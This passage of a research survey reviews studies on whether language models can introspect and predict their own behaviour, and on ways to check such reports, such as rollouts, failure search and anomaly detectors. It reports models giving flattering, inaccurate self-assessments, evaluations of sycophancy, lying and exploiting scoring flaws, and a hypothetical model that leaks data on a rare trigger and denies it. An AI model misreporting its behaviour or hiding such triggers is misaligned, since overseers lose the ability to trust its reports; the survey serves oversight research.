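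where $x_i$ is its measurement on attribute $i$ and the fraction places that measurement between the lowest and highest possible values. Take a character who gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 50, and two washing machines that are otherwise equal. One is at 20% of the noise range and 80% of the capacity range, so these attributes contribute −20 + 40 = 20. The other is at 70% and 90%, which gives −70 + 45 = −25. The character prefers the first.

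The training data contained only such choices and never stated the weights. When asked afterwards how much each attribute had counted, the models answered accurately. General knowledge of how people choose washing machines can't explain this, because the weights were random. But the models might have stored a description of the preferences during training and consulted it later, without any access to the decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility themselves, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026).

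Such a stored description could be useful to a developer. But the models had made the relevant kind of choice many times in training, which gave them a basis for learning the description. A model has no such history to learn from when describing its behaviour in a state that training never reached.

### Nine behaviours, measured and then predicted

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model that correctly describes how it would behave is describing itself in particular or giving a description that would fit any AI assistant, a question earlier studies had mostly left out. They used nine existing evaluations, covering demographic bias, giving in to pushback, academic ability, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, misuse, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by agents. They tested six small and medium-sized models, and also tested Claude Sonnet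 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into *conditions* and measured a rate for each. In the test of whether the model gives in to pushback, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. A prediction method estimates the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. A score of 1 means the estimates track the differences between conditions perfectly, and 0 means they don't track them at all. They excluded cases where the measurements were too noisy or too uniform for any method to do well.

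Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered 0% for every subject when asked how often it would give in to pushback. When it was shown the exact test questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured behaviour. The average measured rate of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37.

These are some of the averages across models and evaluations:

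| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, with its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, with the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
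| The model about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general didn't. With the exact questions available, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

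One might object that the models behave so similarly that there is little about any one of them to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there is with

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the best correlation that the noise allows. If these were 0.6 and 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation would be specific to the model. The actual estimates ranged from about 4% for academic ability to about 97% for tests of whether agents follow a policy.

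The objection holds for academic ability but not for the policy tests. On the two sets of policy tests, plain self-reports had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08. Self-predictions made with the exact test items did better, at 0.11 and 0.22, while answers about agents in general had correlations of −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves had correlations of 0.24 and 0.21, so the advantage of self-predictions may not reflect self-knowledge. The model also saw only the opening of each long interaction, so the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting a conversation.

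One result is better evidence of self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar statistically removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions made with the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with what was left. This could reflect some self-knowledge, or a generic reading of the questions that the other models' behaviour happened not to reflect.

Asking about the model itself clearly made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the exact questions, the gap was still 0.09. For academic ability, where a high rate is good, models estimated their own rate higher than that of AI agents in general.

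The largest models' self-reports weren't detectably better than those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they were better by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. The evaluations are also public, and a model that recognised one might behave better than usual, in which case its self-description could be right about ordinary use but look wrong in the test.

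Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to predict their own behaviour by training each on records of its measured behaviour. The predictions improved, but the training also changed the behaviour, so they partly described the models as they were before training. Later training invalidated the proofs about the lander in a similar way. Learning to predict overall rates also didn't improve predictions for single prompts, or the reverse, and gains on one evaluation didn't carry over broadly to others.

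### Models that predict their own words better than others do

Naphade and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*, with a different kind of question. For any function $f$ of a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$, they call a model *f-introspective* if it can accurately compute

$$f(\pi, s)$$

directly, without first writing out its behaviour. For example, $f$ could be the second word of the model's response to a text. They call this *policy introspection*, and reserve *mechanistic introspection* for questions about the model's weights or activations. Their four tests are:

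- The model predicts one of the first ten words of its response to a prompt.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after writing out its reasoning.
- It identifies which of five versions of a question led to a given response.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On average, models were more accurate about their own behaviour than other models were (p = 0.021). The clue test did little to distinguish the models, since they all scored above 90%.

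This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's result. When a model is asked for the fifth word of a response, it can give the word it would write itself, which is more likely to match its own response than another model's. The other models were also easier to beat than those in Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction test, because they had no training on the target's behaviour. The model does have an advantage in predicting itself, but the advantage concerns a short response to a prompt it has already been given.

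Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked for rates across many prompts. They suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to read out a property of one response because that property exists somewhere in the forward pass that produces the response. No single forward pass contains a rate across many contexts, since the rate exists only as a consequence of the weights. This would explain both sets of results, though neither paper tests it directly.

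The ethical dilemmas go further, since reasoning takes many forward passes. Let $p$ be the model's choice probabilities after reasoning, $p'$ its immediate prediction of that choice, and $p^*$ its immediate answer to the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues compared them using the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If the model chooses option A 90% of the time after reasoning, a prediction of 80% gives a divergence of 0.04, while an immediate answer with only 40% on A gives 0.55. In GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were.

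Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has latent access to its long-term behaviour, but their analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests another explanation. When they asked it for a prediction, one late layer spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. Copying that attention pattern into the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9% of the shift in its answer. They think the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction may have led the model to consider its decision more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the one it reaches after reasoning.

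In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly assigned word. Afterwards it was more likely to give the right word when asked what its first word would be, although no training example had asked this. Training may simply have made each word more likely whenever its question appeared, which would be enough for a correct self-report without the model examining anything.

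### The privileged-access test

A model has *privileged access* to a fact about itself if it can report the fact when an equally informed outsider couldn't infer it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) makes this more precise by counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting under this definition, because anyone else in the room could read it too.

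Researchers tested four models on their *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the actual setting, models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They did no better than chance, and no better than a different model that read the same sentence. A defender of self-reports could reply that the network never receives the temperature as an input, because software applies it to the network's outputs. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether models can report facts that the network itself computes.

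Singh and colleagues examined two studies that do concern the network's own activations. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations for a set of sentences and sorted the sentences into two groups by their activations along one direction. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model often succeeded, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

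To test this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the *input embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them. These classifiers did at least as well as the model. In another version of the task, the labels originally showed whether a sentence described an ethical violation. When Singh and colleagues replaced them with labels from an arbitrary direction, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

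The second study tested whether models can report the relative strength of a remembered fact and a contradicting claim in the text, such as Paris and Rome for the capital of France. Each of the two beliefs had three possible labels. For one of the beliefs, Llama 3 70B gave the right label 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%.

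These results show that the original tests couldn't establish whether the models used the same cues as the classifiers, which is all Singh and colleagues claim. They also accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the privileged-access condition. But they object that a model can simulate its own response without representing anything about its internal states, and they require such a representation for introspection in the strong sense. This objection matters less for predicting behaviour, because an accurate simulation is useful even if it doesn't count as introspection.

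### Detecting an injected concept

*Concept injection* avoids cues in the input because researchers change the model's activations and leave the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, where he had told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed any. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away.

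With the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false alarm rate at about zero. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes, without that influence passing through text the model has already written. He also requires that the model represent the fact that it is in that state, but concedes that he has only indirect evidence for this. He stresses that models usually fail and that injection puts them in an unnatural situation.

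Another of his experiments shows that an answer can depend on internal states and still be wrong. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model said it had meant to write the word, although it hadn't chosen the word in either case.

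In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in 80 control trials. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. The model apparently detected something unusual but could not identify it.

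Even tests of whether a model detects injected thoughts need careful controls, because an injection can also make the model more inclined to answer yes. In a setting chosen to favour real detection, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald think there is a genuine effect in those settings.

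Singh and colleagues added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injections. They still couldn't tell the two apart when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. This supports the view that the models respond to anything irregular.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, give the best evidence against reading the result so narrowly. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection, but its middle layers carried a clear signal of one, which weakened in the final layers. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which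 of nine concepts they had injected, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection makes the concept's name more likely whether or not the model recognises it as injected.

The latest evidence suggests that detecting an injection may be easier than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered the activations on one of them and asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

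| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

With random weights, before any training, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The architecture alone therefore carries a trace of the change forward to later tokens, and a model could learn to report this trace without having access to anything else in its computation. The released model's accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers altered the activations, falling from 89.6% at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6.

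A general sensitivity to irregular activations could still be useful, for example to flag an unfamiliar input. But it wouldn't show what the model would do with that input.

### Reports and choices with a common cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for the connection between report and behaviour. They repeated the experiment with random preferences on Qwen3 models, using 100 characters, and tracked two correlations during training. One measured how well the choices followed the intended preferences, and the other measured how well the stated weights matched the choices.

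In the 32-billion-parameter model, the first correlation was 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but the second was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps they were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned the behaviour long before it could describe it, and it learned to describe it without any descriptions in the training data. Smaller models learned the choices about as well but never learned to describe them accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the second correlation was negative, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

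The researchers suspect that the accuracy of a model's self-reports depends partly on where in the network its preferences are stored. When they removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, they found the preferences five or six layers earlier in the accurate model than in the inaccurate one. They then trained only the early layers of a smaller model, which forced the preferences to be stored there, and its self-reports improved markedly. This may be because the layers that put information into words can use only what earlier layers have computed.

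They also built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair could report its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. As a causal check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the effect.

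This is direct evidence that a verbal report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. But the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet certify an individual model. The preferences were also simple, and researchers had just trained them into the model.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) connects this work with the injection experiments. The parts of a model that detect anomalies were also involved in reporting signals that arise naturally inside it, so injection tests may reveal something about ordinary self-reports. The experiments don't settle whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

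Training can also improve self-prediction in more ordinary situations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and tested which changes to the prompt removed it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models got better at this on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts.

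That is wider generalization than earlier training of this kind achieved. But the models had a transcript of their own behaviour when they answered, which they wouldn't have for a wholly new situation. The researchers also don't claim that the improvement comes from introspection, since a model could instead learn general rules about how prompts affect assistants.

### Unusual behaviour in a rare state

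Suppose two models behave identically except in a rare set of states $R$, where one of them leaks private data. If their answers come only from general knowledge $k$ about AI assistants, then both compute the same function

$$r(s, k)$$

for any state $s$. Inside $R$ they give the same answer about different behaviour, so at least one answer is wrong. Better general knowledge can't fix this, because it concerns what assistants have in common.

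Because the trigger is rare, the error would hardly affect an average score. A model could score far higher than those in *Strangers to Themselves* and still be wrong about the one behaviour a developer needs to find.

The answer must depend on the weights that cause that behaviour to describe it correctly. Self-simulation would achieve this if the question contained the state word for word, including the trigger, but anyone with the exact text could run the model on it. A self-report would be most useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger and asks whether there is any situation in which the model would leak data. That question might not activate the relevant weights.

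Defenders of self-reports can point to Betley and colleagues' models, which sometimes reported having a trigger even though the question didn't contain it. Atkinson and colleagues' large model also learned to describe preferences that no text had stated. Most tests that found no self-knowledge used models that nobody had trained to report on themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore treats privileged access as possible for some tasks under favourable conditions.

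Sceptics can answer that in both cases fine-tuning had repeatedly trained the behaviour. A by-product of training, like the small network's behaviour beyond $x = 2.75$, never occurred during training, so nothing there would have connected it to anything the model can put into words. Blandfort and Pawar's attempt to train self-knowledge also changed the behaviour the models were supposed to describe.

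The flattering bias limits what one can learn from a denial. Suppose 1% of models leak data in some rare state and, when asked, 98% of the leaking models and 99% of the harmless ones would deny it. A denial would then lower the chance that a model leaks data from 1% to 0.99%. If only half of the leaking models denied it, a denial would lower the chance to about 0.5%. The value of the answer therefore depends on how often models with the hidden behaviour admit to it, and measuring that requires models already known to have the behaviour.

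## How can a wrong answer be caught before anyone relies on it?

If someone can specify the situation they are worried about, they can run the policy in it and compare its behaviour with what was predicted from its representations. This is the strongest check because it observes the behaviour directly. Weaker checks are for cases where people don't know which situation to try, or have too many to try.

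### Running the policy from the state in question

Suppose the network's largest output in some lander state is 180, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. We can check this by setting the simulator to that state and running the policy from there, which is called a *rollout*. If the rewards, discounted by 0.99 per step, add up to −60, the estimate was 240 points too high. When the policy or the environment is partly random, one rollout shows only one possible outcome, so the estimate should be compared with the average over many. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 100 points, 100 rollouts estimate that average to within about 20 points.

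This assumes the simulator matches the place where the policy will act. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates five ways the two can differ: the starting states, the environment's response to actions, the rewards, the observations, and how the software turns the network's outputs into actions. If obstacles that stood still in the simulator move in reality, the first action in a simulated rollout is still right and only the later states are wrong. If the real camera view is shifted by one square, even the first action can be wrong. A change in the rewards doesn't change a trained policy's actions but makes its value estimates wrong.

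### Sending the question to a fresh copy

A language model's situation is a text, so the equivalent of a rollout is sending that text to a fresh copy of the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how much this differs from asking the model what it would do. They wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions that gave the person's race and gender and one that gave neither. The answer to that last version is the model's decision when it actually lacks this information.

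They expressed each answer as log-odds, $\ln(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no}))$, and computed its average distance from the truly blind answer:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full scenario | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, with a request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full scenario, then a redacted one in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

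When asked to imagine not knowing, the models gave answers further from the blind ones than when given no instruction, so the imagined answers are of no use for predicting the blind ones. The distances are measured in log-odds, which exaggerate changes when a model is already nearly certain (going from 5 to 9 only raises the chance of "yes" from 99.3% to 99.99%), so they don't show how many decisions flipped.

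The last row fits the definition of a state as the whole text so far. A conversation that still contains the person's race and gender is a different state from the redacted scenario alone, even if the model is told to ignore those details.

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending prompts to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked what they would have decided without knowing, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. But 18% of GPT-4.1's calls and 65% of Qwen's still contained gendered pronouns, so the copy wasn't blind in those cases, and some calls left out the question. When the researchers instead supplied a copy's answer to a properly redacted prompt, both models mostly adopted it, and their final answers were closer to the blind answers than in any row of the table.

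The models were less willing to adopt the copy's answer in a second experiment, which involved disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 went against the copy in about a fifth of cases, and did so more often when the copy had sided against the user. It is therefore safer to read the copy's answer directly than to rely on the model to pass it on.

Blandfort and Pawar also had to run their models many times to get the rates they scored self-reports against. That is practical for short prompts. It is harder for an agent that works for hours with files and other people, because a faithful copy of its situation has to include them too.

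### Steering the policy into new states

Ordinary recordings of a policy show only the states it usually visits. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, get recordings from elsewhere in three steps:

1. Run the policy in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let a second policy, built to explore, take over for a fixed number of steps.
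3. Give control back to the original policy and record what it does.

The exploring policy gets to the new state through legal moves, so the state is reachable, at least in the training environment. A solver may return states that no sequence of legal moves can reach.

Frost and colleagues tested whether these recordings from new states help people predict what a policy will do. Their policy moved through a small grid of four rooms. It had trained from the top-left room and usually failed when it started in another. Participants recruited online watched ten videos, then saw the policy in an unfamiliar room and picked its real continuation out of three, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Participants who had watched ordinary recordings were right 4% of the time. Those who had watched recordings of the moments when the policy was most confident in its action were right 15% of the time,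 and those who had watched the recordings from new states were right 36% of the time.

Each group had only ten people, so these figures are rough, but 4% is far below chance. One of the two wrong options showed an agent that always succeeds, and people who had only watched successes probably chose it. The new recordings no longer misled people, but people learned little from them. In a second task, participants predicted whether the policy would succeed. The three groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, and the differences were not significant.

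The study is less discouraging for someone checking a report, because nobody has to generalise from ten videos. A program can compare a value estimate or a probe's output with what happened in thousands of such recordings. Obtaining the exploring policy is harder. Frost and colleagues wrote theirs by hand to cover the four rooms evenly, but a larger environment would need a trained one, and any states it fails to reach stay unchecked. The method also can't cover states that are unreachable in the training environment, or a change to the physics of the whole environment.

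### Searching for failures

Spreading tests evenly is inefficient if failures are rare and concentrated. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict from an episode's starting conditions how likely the policy is to fail. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the same policy failed often. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

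They tried this on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet, with five trained agents for each. These are the medians:

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random tests | Episodes, guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The humanoid had trained for just under 300,000 episodes. With one fall in 110,000, even 300,000 random tests would miss every fall with a probability of

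$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{110{,}000}\right)^{300{,}000} \approx 6.5\%,$$

so evaluation would cost more than training. Uesato and colleagues also tried the obvious shortcut of rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid agent, none of those starts caused a failure any more, although the agent still fell from others.

The risk predictor is itself a learned report about the policy, but its errors do limited damage here because it only decides where to test. Any failure that turns up is real. The same holds when the aim is to estimate how often the policy fails. If the tests draw starting condition $x_t$ with density $q(x_t)$, while ordinary use would produce it with density $p(x_t)$, the estimate is

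$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is *importance sampling*. Suppose 1% of roads are icy, and a car crashes on one icy road in 100 and never elsewhere, so that its true rate is 1 in 10,000. If half of 1,000 tests use icy roads, we expect five crashes. Each counts for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is 0.1/1,000, which is correct. Ordinary testing would need 10,000 runs to expect a single crash.

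A poor predictor makes this estimate noisy but doesn't bias it. Most estimates can still come out too low if the predictor rates some dangerous starts as nearly safe, because the tests then rarely include them. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 guided episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 random episodes.

Uesato and colleagues say their main assumption is that the finished policy fails in ways related to its earlier failures. That might not hold if the policy's goal went wrong late in training. They also restricted the search to starting conditions that the training environment can produce, so the search would never have tried a CoinRun level with the coin in the wrong place.

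### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Instead of testing the answer, one can test whether the input resembles the data on which the answer was reliable. A common way is to measure distance in the policy's hidden activations. *Deep-SVDD*, for example, trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point $c$, and scores a new input $s$ by

$$\lVert \phi(s) - c \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the network's output. A high score means "unfamiliar".

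Another way is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that differ only in their random seed, and flag inputs on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed twice as often on unusual photos, which suggests this could work. But the small network from earlier shows that comparing only the networks' actions can miss an error. At $x = 3$ a network of that form outputs $2.5 + w$, where $w$ is the weight left over from before training. If five copies have leftover weights between −0.5 and 0.5, their outputs lie between 2 and 3, so all five go right, although the policy itself, with $w = -3$, goes left. Comparing the outputs would flag this input, because they were identical in every visited state and differ here.

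Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had learned to run to the right, but the coin was somewhere else in the test levels. When a detector raised an alarm, a second agent, trained on such levels, chose the next action. Five of the detectors used the first agent's action probabilities, for instance by raising an alarm when no action was much more probable than the others.

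All five detectors led to more coins than no help, but the alarms mostly came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared. Deep-SVDD did somewhat better when it used the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. But asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the detectors based on action probabilities and did about as well as Deep-SVDD.

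### Why a detector can miss the coin

A detector that reads the policy's activations, like any other report based on them, can pick up only differences that the activations record. CoinRun's training levels never required the agent to represent the coin separately from the end wall, so the agent's activations may look ordinary on a level with a misplaced coin.

Trinh and colleagues looked for evidence of this by training two controllers on the altered levels to decide when to call for help. This method isn't usable in practice, since it requires training on levels that are supposed to be unknown, but it shows what a controller can learn from each input. The controller that received the game image called for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and in none without it. The one that received the agent's activations called for help in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it,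 mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

The researchers conclude that the agent's activations don't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because asking for help near ledges worked so well that training may never have taught the second controller to use a faint coin signal. A linear probe on the same activations would be a more direct test. A detector that uses the raw image doesn't depend on what the agent represents, but the coin covers very few pixels, and Deep-SVDD on images barely outdid the detectors based on action probabilities.

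Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the helper keeps control for the rest of the level. An ensemble and Deep-SVDD did no better than calling the helper at random at the start of a level. Two simpler rules did best, one calling the helper when the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold, and the other calling it with a small fixed probability at every step. The second rule uses no information about the state. At 1% per step, it has called for help in 39% of levels after 50 steps and in 87% after 200, so long levels usually get help. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

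### Thresholds with a guarantee

Every detector needs a threshold, and *conformal prediction* sets one with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose we have recorded 99 moments when a robot needed help, with an uncertainty score for each. We raise an alarm whenever a new score is at least as high as the 20th lowest of these. If the next moment when the robot needs help comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the chance of missing it is at most 20%. This guarantee holds for any kind of network, even if the scores are poor.

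Poor scores lead to many false alarms. *INSIGHT* (2025) compared ways of deciding when a robot run by a vision-language-action model should ask for help. In familiar conditions, a conformal threshold on the model's uncertainty caught 82% of the moments that needed help, but two thirds of its alarms were false. A classifier trained on labelled examples caught 78%, and a fifth of its alarms were false.

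The guarantee doesn't hold in unfamiliar states, because scores there don't come from the distribution used to set the threshold. Torrielli and colleagues' adjusted confidence for activation oracles has the same weakness. The report on the small network was far more confident at $x = 10$, where it was wrong, than in any visited state, so a rule that flags low confidence would rate that answer as safer than any from a visited state.

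### What 3,000 clean tests show

The formula for missing a rare trigger, $(1-p)^n$, also gives the chance that a policy with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent tests. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which this equals 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. This bound requires no assumptions about the network, but it applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from.

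Suppose the policy always fails in a region that receives one test in a million. There is a 99.7% chance that 3,000 tests will all miss that region and the record will be clean. If conditions then change so that 1% of real situations fall there, the policy will fail ten times as often as the bound allowed, because the bound was correct only for the original distribution. It would take three million tests to have a 95% chance of hitting the region even once. For networks small enough to solve, a solver proof could cover the region without any test hitting it.

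A policy's good results sometimes carry over to new conditions. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) trained a PPO policy to adjust an online service's resources under randomly varying traffic, then tested it on five other traffic patterns. The policy never broke the service's performance limits under constant, periodic or steadily changing traffic, but it broke them an average of 13.7 times under bursts and 19.1 times under sudden surges. Testing only the first three patterns would have missed these failures.

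### Estimating what sampling can't reach

Some methods try to estimate probabilities that are too small for ordinary testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a benchmark for these methods, using transformers of one, two and four layers. The inputs are random strings from eight precisely defined distributions, such as hexadecimal characters. Each method must estimate how often a particular token will be the model's top prediction for the next token. The benchmark uses tokens for which this probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured with $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) model runs, but limits each method to 65,536 runs.

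Two of their methods use importance sampling, like Uesato and colleagues' estimates. They search for inputs that make the token more likely, then reweight the results. A third, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, uses random inputs instead of searching. It records the final activations for $n$ random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts $a$ and $b$, and combines every $a$ with every $b$ to get $n^2$ artificial activations. Suppose the network outputs the token when $a + b$ is at least 5, and three inputs gave (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None of these sums reaches 5, but one of the nine combinations does (3 + 3), so the estimate is 1/9, or about 11%. This is reasonable if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but if the network never makes both large at once, the true probability is zero.

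Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by the decomposition, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because some inputs are practically impossible to find. In an extreme case, a network might compute a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

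That ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the searches often find nothing for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero.

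They also proposed a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, keeps the samples that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so six stages that each keep 10% give one in a million. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat or matched the decomposition. When underestimates counted for much more, the decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the preferable error in a safety check.

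Neither method gives a guaranteed bound. The fitted distribution is itself learned, so it may be wrong far from its data. The activations it produces may not correspond to any text, just as a solver's states may be unreachable. All these results come from tiny models and single tokens.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) work with full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. For a specific harmful answer, a forward pass gives that chance exactly, and they call it the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They forecast rare behaviours from how the highest of these probabilities grow as they try more prompts.

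Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The values of $-\ln p$ are 9.21 and 6.91, so ten times as many prompts reduced it by a quarter. The method assumes that this continues:

| Prompts | $-\ln p$ of the worst | Probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
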